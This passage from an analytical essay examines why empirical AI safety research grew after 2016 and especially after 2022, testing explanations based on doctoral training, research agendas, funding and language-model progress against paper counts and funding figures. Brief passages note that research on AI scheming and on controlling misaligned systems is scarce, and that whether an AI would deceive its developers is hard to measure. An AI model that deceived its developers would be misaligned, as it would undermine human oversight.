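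Leike was recruiting at the time, and the interviewers worked for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take up careers in fields like AI safety, so both sides had reason to make the switch sound easy. Still, a team leader who needed safety PhDs would presumably have asked for them.

### The growing share of outsiders

The conference papers are a much larger sample but contain less information about each author. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (56 per cent) either had an author who worked at a known safety organisation or funder, or credited one in the acknowledgements. In 2026 the share was 16 per cent, or 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available.

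Papers linked to the organisations increased 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, while papers with no such link increased 200-fold, from four to 804. The share of linked papers in 2019 is uncertain, because one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points. The 2026 share is more reliable. The count uses a fixed list of organisations and misses perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but even if it had missed half of all the links, two-thirds of the 2026 papers would still have none.

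An outsider in this count may never have changed field. A doctoral student who joined an ordinary machine-learning group in 2022 and wrote about attacks on chatbots in 2025, for example, was neither a switcher nor trained by a safety programme. Someone who learned the subject at CHAI and then moved to a university department that isn't on the list would be wrongly counted as an outsider, and so would that person's students. The earlier estimates of how many students the programmes reached suggest that such people could account for only a small part of the 804.

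MATS is credited with leading 48 papers over the whole period, the most of any organisation on the list. It is a training programme in which newcomers work with an experienced safety researcher for a few months. The Montreal institute Mila has 46 and Google DeepMind 42. The comparison is biased towards MATS, which gets credit even when it appears only in a paper's acknowledgements, while a company gets credit only if its own people led the work. Google DeepMind has 107 papers with at least one author from the company, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51.

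MATS's position suggests that training and mentoring in AI safety produce papers, as we would expect if the pipeline explanation were right. But the training takes months, so the field did not have to wait for people to finish PhDs before they could do useful research, at least once it had mentors and many people already had the technical background.

### Were academics already doing the work?

Outsiders may have been contributing to AI safety long before anyone counted them. Gavin Leech made this case in 2020 in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Few people called themselves AI safety researchers, even compared with the size of a single academic subfield. But some ordinary AI research makes present systems safer, and some of the work on present systems will help with far more advanced ones. Leech concluded that universities were already doing a good deal of safety research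 without calling it that, and he expected them to eventually do more than the dedicated organisations.

Leech put rough numbers on this. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. The relevant share of their work, SR, is:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and S is the share that tries to make present systems safe. CS is the part of capability research that also helps with present safety, and SL is the part of present safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. To be cautious, Leech then treated each unit of this work as 80 per cent less useful than work aimed directly at advanced AI.

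As an invented example, if C is 90 per cent, S is 2 per cent, and CS and SL are both 10 per cent, then SR is 1.1 per cent. That is 924 of 84,000 researchers, equivalent to 185 dedicated ones after the discount. Leech counted 37 people working full-time on safety among those who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, so on these figures the academics contribute several times as much. But SL multiplies both halves of the formula, so if it is 1 per cent instead of 10, the equivalent falls from 185 to 18. Nobody had measured SL, and Leech had low confidence in all the individual estimates.

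Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, disputed this part of the argument. Shlegeris thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that Leech was roughly right, but considered it likelier that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will not help much with its core problems. Shlegeris estimated that dedicated researchers had done about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. If so, tens of thousands of academics had together contributed less than half as much as perhaps a hundred dedicated researchers. Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples as counter-evidence. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and then named two pieces of work that dedicated researchers had produced in 2019 alone and that seemed more significant.

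Rohin Shah, who did a PhD at CHAI and now works on safety at DeepMind, largely sided with Shlegeris. He accepted that the overlaps existed but doubted that they were large, and compared Leech's conclusion to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. But he strongly agreed that people outside the existing safety community would do much of the work in future, though perhaps in industry, without academia ever getting involved.

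The forecast about outsiders has proved correct, and academia did get involved. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together appear on at most 232 of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, about a tenth. Some of the rest will have come from other companies, but most presumably came from universities.

Neither Leech nor the two critics thought that the world lacked people who could run experiments on neural networks, and for the pipeline explanation that agreement matters more than who was right about SL. They disagreed about how much those people's work was worth if it wasn't aimed at the problem. Another commenter on the essay could not say whether being unaware of the risks makes a researcher's work on a relevant topic 10 per cent less useful or 98 per cent less useful, and concluded that persuading academics to aim at the problem could bring huge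 gains. Persuasion can be slow, but it doesn't require the five and a half years that a doctorate takes.

Shlegeris also doubted that senior academics could teach much about alignment, but his doubt can be used to argue that the pipeline mattered. If focused attention is what counts, and students learn from their supervisors what to attend to, then a shortage of supervisors who cared about alignment would have held back the valuable part of the field without affecting the rest.

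### How fast and how far researchers move

The pandemic showed how quickly scientists can take up a new subject. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?*, researchers published 89,000 papers on COVID-19 in 2020, and 67 per cent of the authors had no relevant earlier work. They came from economics, education and engineering as well as medicine. Even those who had worked on related subjects moved further from their earlier research than they usually did between papers. No new training programme could have produced these authors that quickly.

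The researchers most likely to start working on COVID-19 were well into their careers and had published a lot, so the people who moved were not mainly beginners. Funding does not seem to have prompted the move. Grants in 2020 tended to support work close to what a researcher was already doing, and papers on COVID-19 were less likely than others to name a funder.

These figures come from an early version of *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which Hill, Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They measured how far each new paper departs from its author's previous work by comparing the journals it cites with those the author cited before. An immunologist who keeps citing the same immunology journals in the same proportions scores zero. If the same person writes about traffic during the pandemic and cites only transport journals, the score is close to one. They calculated this score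 for millions of papers and patents and looked at how often the papers were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field and year.

Hill and colleagues found that researchers who stayed closest to their previous work were more than three times as likely to write a highly cited paper as those who moved furthest from it. Of the papers with the smallest moves, 7.4 per cent were highly cited, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. If moving made no difference, the share would be 5 per cent at every distance. They found this pivot penalty across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and in research on COVID-19. It has grown over the past five decades.

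Citations are an imperfect guide to quality, and a reviewer had other doubts about the working paper. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data and the breadth of the method, but says that the rewards for a move may arrive late or that journals' preferences may have changed. It also questions the use of journals, instead of fields, to measure the distance of a move.

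That last choice matters a lot for AI safety. Someone who moves from making image-recognition systems more accurate to making them harder to fool will keep citing papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, so the move is short on this measure and the penalty should be slight. A physicist who joins a company to train language models moves much further. Most of the growth in safety papers has been in topics close to ordinary machine learning, so the typical switcher has probably made a short move.

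Even with the full penalty for changing subject, outsiders would produce more highly cited papers than insiders because they wrote many more papers. In the worst case for outsiders, all 804 papers from 2026 without a link to a safety organisation would be the largest possible changes of subject, and all 150 linked papers would be the smallest. About 18 of the outsiders' papers (2.2 per cent) would then be highly cited, compared with 11 of the insiders' (7.4 per cent).

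### Deep learning after 2012

Many machine learning researchers had also changed subject a decade earlier. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at Toronto, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Until then, most computer vision researchers had designed by hand the features a program should look for, such as edges and their directions.

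Vision researchers gave up hand-designed features within a few years. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to analyse the titles and abstracts of 19,243 vision papers. The share using hand-designed features fell from 45 per cent in 2010 to 1 per cent in 2019, while the share using deep networks rose from zero to about 79 per cent. Papers disputing the old approach became noticeably more common in the first quarter of 2013, just after AlexNet. Language research later changed almost as fast. Recurrent networks, which read text one word after another, peaked at 43 per cent of papers in 2016 and fell to 7 per cent by 2022, while Transformers, the design behind today's language models, rose from zero to 47 per cent.

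*Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) reports that the share of arXiv papers using deep learning rose after 2012 in almost every branch of computer science.

This began too early for newly trained researchers to explain it. The first American doctoral students to enter after AlexNet started in autumn 2013 and, at the median pace, would have finished in mid-2019. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, date the explosion in neural network research to 2013, so people already in the field must have written most of those papers. The 79 per cent figure for 2019 is weaker evidence, because by then many students who had only ever used deep networks were publishing.

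Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, found that the established researchers who had been most successful, or who worked in long-standing teams, changed their research more slowly. They followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in the decade before the shift, and scored each year's papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to the same person's earlier work. From 2013 on, researchers whose papers scored ten points higher published roughly 0.3 more papers a year at the two conferences, but those papers ranked almost two percentile points lower in citations.

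Hill and colleagues found that moving away from earlier work lowers a paper's impact, while Bao and colleagues found that in machine learning after 2012, staying close to earlier work lowered it. Both can be true, because this pivot penalty is an average over all of science, where most people who move leave a subject that is still doing well. In machine learning after 2012, the old subject was losing its value. The effect Bao and colleagues measured is small, and their data cannot show that changing direction caused the extra citations. But their result makes it hard to assume that a wave of switchers must produce poor work. If language models changed machine learning as much around 2022 as AlexNet had ten years before, researchers who moved to safety may have benefited from the move.

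Many people were able to take up deep learning quickly, and Koch and Peterson give much of the credit to benchmarks, shared tests on which every new system gets a score. Benchmarks showed what counted as progress, and newcomers could learn at once whether an idea worked, without first spending years learning how a field judges good work. *AI Safety Gridworlds* was an early attempt to give safety researchers such tests. By the 2020s they had many more, and Silva found that nearly all safety papers relied on automated scores. Attacks on models and defences against them are easy to score, which may be partly why those topics grew so quickly. It is much harder to score whether a system would deceive its developers once it was able to.

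The deep-learning case supports the pipeline explanation in one respect. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were doctoral students of Hinton, who belonged to a small circle that had kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field preferred other methods. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network that Yann LeCun, another member of the circle, had built in 1989. The main novelty was training a far larger version on graphics chips. The breakthrough therefore came from a few supervisors and their students, although thousands of researchers who changed subject did most of the work that followed. If Hinton had taken no students, deep learning might have taken some years longer to attract those researchers.

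### Numbers without quality?

A defender of the pipeline explanation can concede that the lack of a PhD pipeline didn't limit the number of papers and still argue that it limited their quality. On this view, researchers who change subject can fill conferences within two years, but they keep their old habits and choose problems that suit their old methods. The difficult questions still require people who have spent years thinking about them.

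The pandemic offers some support. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many of the new authors may have lacked the right expertise, and that such hasty research may not be valid. The scarcity of conference papers on scheming and on controlling misaligned systems adds to this support and makes Shlegeris's prediction that people with other aims would neglect the core problems look reasonable.

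That scarcity may have other causes, though. Researchers who study scheming often publish reports and forum posts instead. Experiments on deception also require a model capable of deceiving, which even well-trained researchers didn't have until recently.

The eight papers do not settle the question either. Six of their lead authors had no doctorate from a safety group, and their work shaped how companies train language models, so researchers who switch subjects can clearly do very important work. But a list of famous papers includes only the switchers who succeeded, so it can't be used to judge the average switcher.

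The best evidence for the reply comes from people who change subject at the start of a PhD. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant was applying to a different field from their last degree. Changing field by the average distance lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. Students who had changed field also graduated more slowly, with a rate of finishing about 11 per cent lower at any given time. Yet their publications and citations were similar to those of students who had stayed in their field.

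Established researchers who move a long way get fewer highly cited papers, while people who move at the start of a doctorate seem to publish as well as anyone. This may be because a doctorate gives newcomers several years and a supervisor in the new field. If so, doctoral programmes in AI safety before 2016 would have turned people from physics or mathematics into good safety researchers, rather than the mediocre ones that a quick switch produced. Xiang and colleagues also found signs that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field removes most of the disadvantage that applicants from other fields face in admissions, although the result was not statistically significant on their main measure. Hardly any professor could have written such a letter for AI safety before 2016.

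The comparison is rough, however. Admissions committees reject most applicants, so the students who got in after changing field may have been unusually able. A 22-year-old with a chemistry degree also has much less to unlearn than a chemistry professor. Young people might have done just as well by changing subject at a company, as Ziegler did after leaving Stanford.

A fair test would sort the safety papers from a single year, such as the 370 from 2024, by whether the lead author trained in a safety group, came from elsewhere in machine learning or came from another science. Researchers who could not see the names would then rate how much each paper helps with the problems of advanced AI. If the first group's papers were rated much higher, the missing pipeline would have delayed good safety research by years, even though the number of papers grew rapidly without it.

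## Do research agendas or funding explain the dates better?

Research agendas and funding both explain the start of empirical safety research better than its growth. The main arguments for running experiments on neural networks were public by the end of 2016, and the first well-known experiments followed within about a year, but papers stayed rare until 2022. Funding and the number of papers rose at similar rates until about 2021. After that, the number of papers grew far faster than the funding available for them.

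### From idealised agents to working systems

The framing explanation holds that early researchers avoided experiments because of how they pictured the problem. If so, experiments should start soon after someone makes a good case for them. Accepting an argument doesn't take five years, and people who can already train neural networks could produce a first paper within a year or two. Researchers who held the old view should start last.

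The old view came mainly from MIRI, which spent its early years publicising AI risk and turned to technical research in 2013. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that aligning real smarter-than-human systems would eventually take a great deal of work, but that most of this work was "difficult if not impossible" to begin without a working design for such a system. MIRI therefore picked problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face.

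One of them was logical uncertainty. Someone who has not computed the trillionth digit of pi should presumably give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so ordinary probability theory requires each candidate to have a probability of 0 or 1. Another problem was how a system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Researchers can work on both problems with a whiteboard, and a neural network would have been little help.

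In 2015, Open Philanthropy described the usual picture of dangerous AI as an agent that predicts the outcomes of each available action, scores them with a utility function, and takes the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the function counts the paperclips a factory makes. If the agent can only run or stop the machine, it runs the machine and nobody is harmed. If it can also seize the steelworks, the same function leads to disaster. An experiment on a weak system tests only the few actions that system can take, so it can go perfectly even when the utility function is dangerous. Neural networks looked especially unhelpful because they contain no written-out utility function to inspect, and some other design might have replaced them before AI became dangerous. For someone with this picture, the valuable result is a proof that holds however many actions become available.

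Open Philanthropy already had doubts about the picture, since it thought people might well build advanced non-agent AI tools before they built advanced AI agents. A flaw in U can also show up when A is small. The learning system in the 2017 backflip paper could act only in simple simulations, but it sometimes found odd, unwanted behaviour that scored well.

Researchers developed the case for working on existing methods between May and November 2016. In May, MIRI (2016) announced that three of its researchers, half the team, would spend at least a year mainly on a new machine learning agenda.

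*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June. Its running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase on its way to a mess, hide the mess instead of cleaning it up, or try something dangerous while learning. Amodei and colleagues also asked how people could supervise a system when they can't check everything it does, and how it would behave in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. For each problem, they suggested experiments that machine-learning researchers could start straight away.

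In July, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out MIRI's own version. It surveyed eight research areas and focused on how to give a learning system the right objective and how to prevent harm when the objective is slightly wrong. MIRI said it would divide its time about equally between this agenda and the old one (*New paper*, 2016).

Paul Christiano made the most general argument in November. He used the word "prosaic" for advanced AI that people might build from known methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He argued that nobody could rule out such AI or say how to align it, and that building it might not teach them how. But researchers could start on the problem at once, because they could already study the methods.

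MIRI soon moved back towards theory. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) still presented the newer agenda that February, but the next two research fellows MIRI recruited were to work mainly on the older one. Later that year MIRI scaled back the newer agenda, as the researchers behind it left or took leave. In 2018 it announced further research directions, again outside mainstream deep learning, and chose to keep the results private by default. At the end of 2020 it concluded that this work had largely failed, and since 2024 it has prioritized policy and public communication over technical research.

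### Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided how much money to give MIRI and published an unusually frank account of its reasons. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, all from the older agenda. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was relevant to AI safety.

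The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper was a notable exception. The advisers thought the five results were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They added that a supervised student would have produced substantially more, which supports the pipeline explanation's premise that supervision matters.

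The advisers also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy took that possibility seriously. A few months earlier, Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by any route, at 10 per cent or more (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

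Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, which was the largest grant MIRI had ever received, according to MIRI (2016). Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The doubts did not keep the funding low for long. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) records a renewal of $3.75 million over three years.

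The 2016 verdict warrants caution. MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. The four advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) also had their own approach, having just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

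In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, said one source of the disagreement was MIRI's relative pessimism about aligning advanced AI without new methods that had a firmer theoretical basis than the machine learning of the time. Soares thought that only a small, narrow group of possible smarter-than-human systems could be aligned at all. Someone who believes this has a reason to do theory even if deep learning looks likely to succeed, because the aim is to get people to build a different kind of system.

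Open Philanthropy was also concerned that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience with machine learning. The one exception was a recent hire, Jessica Taylor, who became the first author of MIRI's machine-learning agenda. This makes it hard to separate the effect of MIRI's framing from that of its staff's training. MIRI's researchers may have done mathematics because they considered experiments irrelevant. Or they may have found that view persuasive partly because their skills were in mathematics, in which case a shortage of people trained in machine learning helped to produce the framing.

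### Why did six years pass?

The research agendas of 2016 fit the dates of the first experiments very well. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the backflip paper, which appeared a year later. *AI Safety Gridworlds* came out before the end of 2017. Jan Leike moved from theory to experiments within months. MIRI, which had held the old view longest, never made a lasting move to experiments.

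The main conferences accepted only nine safety papers in 2019, three years after the new agendas, and 48 in 2022. If framing had been the only obstacle, the new agendas should have produced a clear rise by about 2018 or 2019.

The conference count may understate the support for the framing explanation because it leaves out work on robustness, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had included. Toner and Acharya found that robustness papers increased rapidly from around 2017, as the explanation predicts. But the increase had begun about two years earlier, so the new agenda can't have prompted it, although it may have encouraged these researchers.

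The new agenda also lacked people to lead it. In February 2017 AI Impacts wrote that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project in the field, and recommended developing more principal investigators, the senior researchers who run projects, to advance the *Concrete Problems* agenda. This is close to the supervisory version of the pipeline explanation. On that account, the change of argument came first, and the shortage of leaders then limited the work that followed.

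A bigger problem for the framing explanation is that few people had ever held the old view of AI systems as idealised maximisers. Perhaps 30 to 50 people worked on AI safety in 2015. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no visible link to a safety organisation, who did not need to abandon the old view if they had never heard of it.

Framing could still have affected outsiders through the field's reputation. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's communication style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment. It also thought some were reluctant to work on the risks because they feared being associated with MIRI. If so, MIRI's framing may have kept out people who would otherwise have tried some experiments, and a poor reputation can outlast the agenda behind it by years. This could plausibly explain the slow growth between 2017 and 2022. It explains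 less well why safety papers then doubled in one year and nearly quadrupled in the next, since reputations usually recover gradually.

The framing explanation is strongest for the years between 2012 and 2016. AI Impacts estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014. About $0.95 million of that went to technical research, nearly all of it at MIRI. Because MIRI preferred mathematics, most of the field's technical money went to mathematical work. By 2016 technical spending had reached about $4.7 million and MIRI's share had fallen to roughly two-fifths, so its preferences could no longer have held back most of the research, even if they had stayed the same.

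### How much money was there?

Funding for AI safety grew from about $3 million in 2015 to an expected total of well over $1 billion in 2026. No single series covers all these years, so the table joins several. AI Impacts estimated what organisations working on the risks of advanced AI spent. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects estimates for 2017 to 2020 and adds up grants from later years. For the last two years, *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what each main funder gave or expects to give. The amounts for 2023, 2025 and 2026 are sums across funders.

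| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million | spending on AI safety | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | spending on AI safety | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $9–10.5 million | spending on AI safety, partly forecast | both of the above |
| 2019 | about $40 million | effective-altruist spending on AI risk | 80,000 Hours, in *An overview* |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | spending on reducing AI risk | Toby Ord, in *An overview* |
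| 2022 | about $32 million | one fund only, February to August | *An overview* |
| 2023 | about $80 million | three philanthropic funds | *An overview* |
| 2024 | $111 million | main funds and public programmes | *An overview* |
| 2025 | about $550 million | eight funders | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion | ten or so funders, expected | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

If spending grew at a constant rate between 2017 and 2019, it was about $20 million in 2018. The row for 2022 includes only the FTX Future Fund, which closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Total spending that year must have been much higher.

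The apparent fivefold rise in funding between 2024 and 2025 comes mostly from a change in what the figures include. For 2024, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, based on its published grants. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its funding for technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Using these figures for both years brings total funding to about $216 million in 2024 and $505 million in 2025, a little more than double.

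Public grant lists can also mislead because they are incomplete. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that effective-altruist grants had been falling steadily since 2022. The author withdrew that conclusion after adding grants that funders had not published or had yet to publish. One commenter thought that Open Philanthropy's public list might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI.

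Large multi-year grants also make single years hard to compare, because the lists record the whole amount in the year of the award. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the organisation's yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and found an average rise of about $9 million a year, after inflation. The seven totals are so scattered that, if there were no trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would still appear about one time in nine.

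### Did papers follow the money?

If a lack of money was the obstacle, papers should follow grants by one to three years. Grants take several months to pass through university offices, and researchers then need time to do the work and get it accepted. For example, AI Impacts assumed that winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition spent nothing that year, 37 per cent of the money in 2016 and 31 per cent in 2017.

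The next table compares funding with the number of safety papers at the three main conferences two years later. It uses $10 million for 2017 funding, and the 2026 paper count leaves out NeurIPS.

| Funding year | Funding | Safety papers two years later | Funding per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $10 million | 9 | $1.1 million |
| 2019 | $40 million | 31 | $1.3 million |
| 2023 | $80 million | 744 | $0.11 million |
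| 2024 | $111 million | 999 | $0.11 million |

Much of the money paid for policy work, training and research published elsewhere, so these amounts don't measure what a paper costs. But if funding determined the number of papers, the ratio should stay roughly constant. At first it does, since funding quadrupled between 2017 and 2019 and papers rose 3.4-fold between 2019 and 2021. That is about as close a match as such small numbers allow, and it suggests that funding may well have determined how fast the number of papers grew in those years.

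Funding doubled between 2019 and 2023, while the number of papers published two years later rose 24-fold. If the ratio of papers to funding had stayed the same, the $80 million of 2023 would have produced about 62 papers in 2025 instead of 744. The result does not depend much on the choice of lag. Funding per paper falls about twelvefold with a two-year lag, sevenfold with a one-year lag and tenfold with a three-year lag.

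The 2023 figure is probably too low, because it covers only the published grants of three funds. Coefficient Giving's own figures imply that the 2024 figure should be multiplied by 2.6. Even with the same correction for 2023, the earlier ratio would give only about 160 papers in 2025. Similar gaps in the 2019 figure would cancel out part of this correction.

AI companies' spending on safety has also grown, but the table doesn't include it after 2017. AI Impacts estimated it at $0.7 million in 2015 and forecast $2.1 million for 2017. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, later cost about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million). This growth could explain an increase in company research, but Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most a tenth of the conference papers.

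The order of events also doesn't fit the funding explanation. The largest jump in papers came in 2024, from research done mainly in 2023, before Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025. Those commitments were on course to nearly triple in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. It seems more likely that funders and researchers were both responding to something else, or that funders were responding to the field's growth.

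The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 offers another rough test. The fund had promised AI safety about $32 million in half a year, and many recipients of its later grants, across all its causes, had to return the money. If philanthropy controlled the number of papers, losing such a large funder should have slowed growth in 2024, but the number of papers nearly quadrupled that year. The test is weak because other funders replaced part of the money and some projects had already received theirs.

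### Who do the papers thank?

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences between 2019 and 2026, 120 credit Open Philanthropy, or about 5 per cent. Ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy therefore dominates philanthropic funding of these papers, but philanthropists visibly funded only a small share of them.

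This count is a lower limit because it misses some acknowledgements and all funding that came through another organisation. For example, Open Philanthropy helped fund the mentoring programme MATS in 2023, but a paper that acknowledges only MATS is not among the 120. Some of the most useful funding may not be mentioned in any paper, such as a travel grant that first got a student interested in the subject.

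Even on a much more generous count, philanthropy doesn't explain most of the papers. About 600 have any confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. If all of those depended on philanthropy, roughly 1,700 papers would remain, nearly three-quarters of the total. Other sources must have supported that work, such as university salaries, ordinary research grants or jobs at companies.

Much of that support existed before 2022. In 2018, a machine-learning professor with students and a few graphics cards could have run experiments like those in *AI Safety Gridworlds* without safety funding. If such professors had the money and did not do the work, they must have had some other reason.

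Some governments and companies began to offer academics money specifically for safety. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI announced $10 million in quick grants in December 2023. This money may have encouraged researchers to switch to safety. But OpenAI's grants came too late for most of the research behind the 2024 papers, and the National Science Foundation's $10 million a year is a small sum to explain the rise from 101 papers to 370.

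### Can money be separated from the pipeline?

The funding and pipeline explanations are hard to tell apart because grants addressed both shortages. When Open Philanthropy paid for a doctoral student, it added both money and a future researcher. Someone who favours the funding explanation can therefore argue that the field had no PhD pipeline only because nobody had paid for one. On this view, a rich donor could have endowed professorships in 2008, and the field would have had graduates by 2016.

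Even if that is true, the two shortages are different. Extra money produces research quickly when trained people are available. Otherwise, it mostly raises the pay of the few who exist, and the field has to wait for new ones. AI Impacts saw some signs of this second situation in 2016. Several key researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised recorded spending significantly but may have increased output less. A lightly funded researcher's recorded cost could rise about tenfold after a move to OpenAI, though the researcher might also achieve more there.

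Most of the money also went to things other than doctorates. Open Philanthropy lists $2,325,000 for the 2019 class of AI fellows, about 6 per cent of the estimated $40 million the field spent that year. All five classes together cost about $9 million, roughly what the whole field spent in 2017. A funder who thought the shortage of PhDs was the main obstacle could have funded many more places, and the fellowship rejected more than 95 per cent of its applicants in 2020 and 2021.

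Funders sometimes lacked ways to spend their money, though not in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute received applications for about ten times what it could give. By 2016 Open Philanthropy had money but few grants ready to make and too few senior staff. The same problem has returned on a larger scale. In a recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving says that it expects to move about $1 billion for AI in 2026 and that it closed one of its calls for proposals because it lacked the staff to keep it open alongside other work.

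In 2016 MIRI had enough money for a small experimental programme, so its choice of mathematics came from its view of the problem or from the skills of its staff. Open Philanthropy found that MIRI had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's budget. AI Impacts assumed that a safety researcher at a company cost about $300,000 a year, including computing power. At that price MIRI could have paid for about eight researcher-years of experiments, though this would have used up its reserve.

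The best evidence against blaming the delay on a shortage of money or technical skill comes from the AI companies. Karnofsky noted in May 2016 that OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion, and the company was hiring some of the best deep-learning researchers in the world. At the end of that year, AI Impacts put safety research at OpenAI and Google Brain, then one of Google's AI labs, at between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time equivalents. OpenAI was only a year old and had not yet spent most of its money. Google Brain, however, was several years old. It also had the staff and computing power to run safety experiments, yet it assigned almost nobody to them.

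## Does the progress of language models explain the dates better?

The progress of language models explains the sharp rise in safety papers after 2022 better than doctoral training, research agendas or funding do. It does much less to explain why safety experiments were so rare between 2012 and 2017, when neural networks already had faults that people could study.

The capability-trend explanation predicts that safety research will increase within a year or two of the arrival of systems that show the problems, that researchers can experiment on, and that companies would pay to fix. That is roughly how long someone who can already run experiments needs to choose a project, finish it and get it accepted. Most of the new authors should have no link to safety programmes, since everyone in machine learning hears about an impressive new system at about the same time. Growth should be fastest in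 topics that the new systems made possible.

The predictions about authors and topics fit well, since most of the growth came from outsiders and from work on attacking, testing and restraining models. The timing needs closer examination because language models arrived over several years.

### Model releases and conference deadlines

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs and answer simple questions about a text. Because OpenAI worried about malicious uses, it at first released only a much smaller version. It later released the largest version with its weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own computers and alter it.

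GPT-3 followed in 2020. According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it had 175 billion of these numbers, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it through an API, a service that takes a customer's text and returns the model's continuation, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

The table sets these releases beside the deadlines for full papers at the three main conferences.

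| Date | Release or deadline | Time from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 announced, small version released | 45 months before |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | about two and a half years before |
| November 2021 | GPT-3 open to developers without a waiting list | 12 months before |
| 28 September 2022 | ICLR 2023 deadline | 2 months before |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | – |
| 26 January 2023 | ICML 2023 deadline | 2 months after |
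| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA, Meta's model for researchers | 3 months after |
| 17 May 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 deadline | 5.5 months after |
| 28 September 2023 | ICLR 2024 deadline | 10 months after |
| 1 February 2024 | ICML 2024 deadline | 14 months after |
| 22 May 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 deadline | nearly 18 months after |

The timing of the 370 safety papers of 2024 fits ChatGPT's release closely. That year's submission deadlines fell ten months after the release for ICLR, 14 months after it for ICML and nearly 18 months after it for NeurIPS. If a typical project takes six months, the authors started work between about four and twelve months after the release. Researchers who finished or dropped their existing projects to study the new system would have started at about that time.

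The same dates rule out a contribution from almost anyone who applied for a doctorate because of ChatGPT. They could have applied that winter at the earliest and started in autumn 2023, around ICLR's deadline. By the NeurIPS deadline the following May, they would have been in the programme for about nine months. Most people who wrote the 2024 papers must therefore have been able to do research when ChatGPT appeared, or have learned quickly outside a doctorate.

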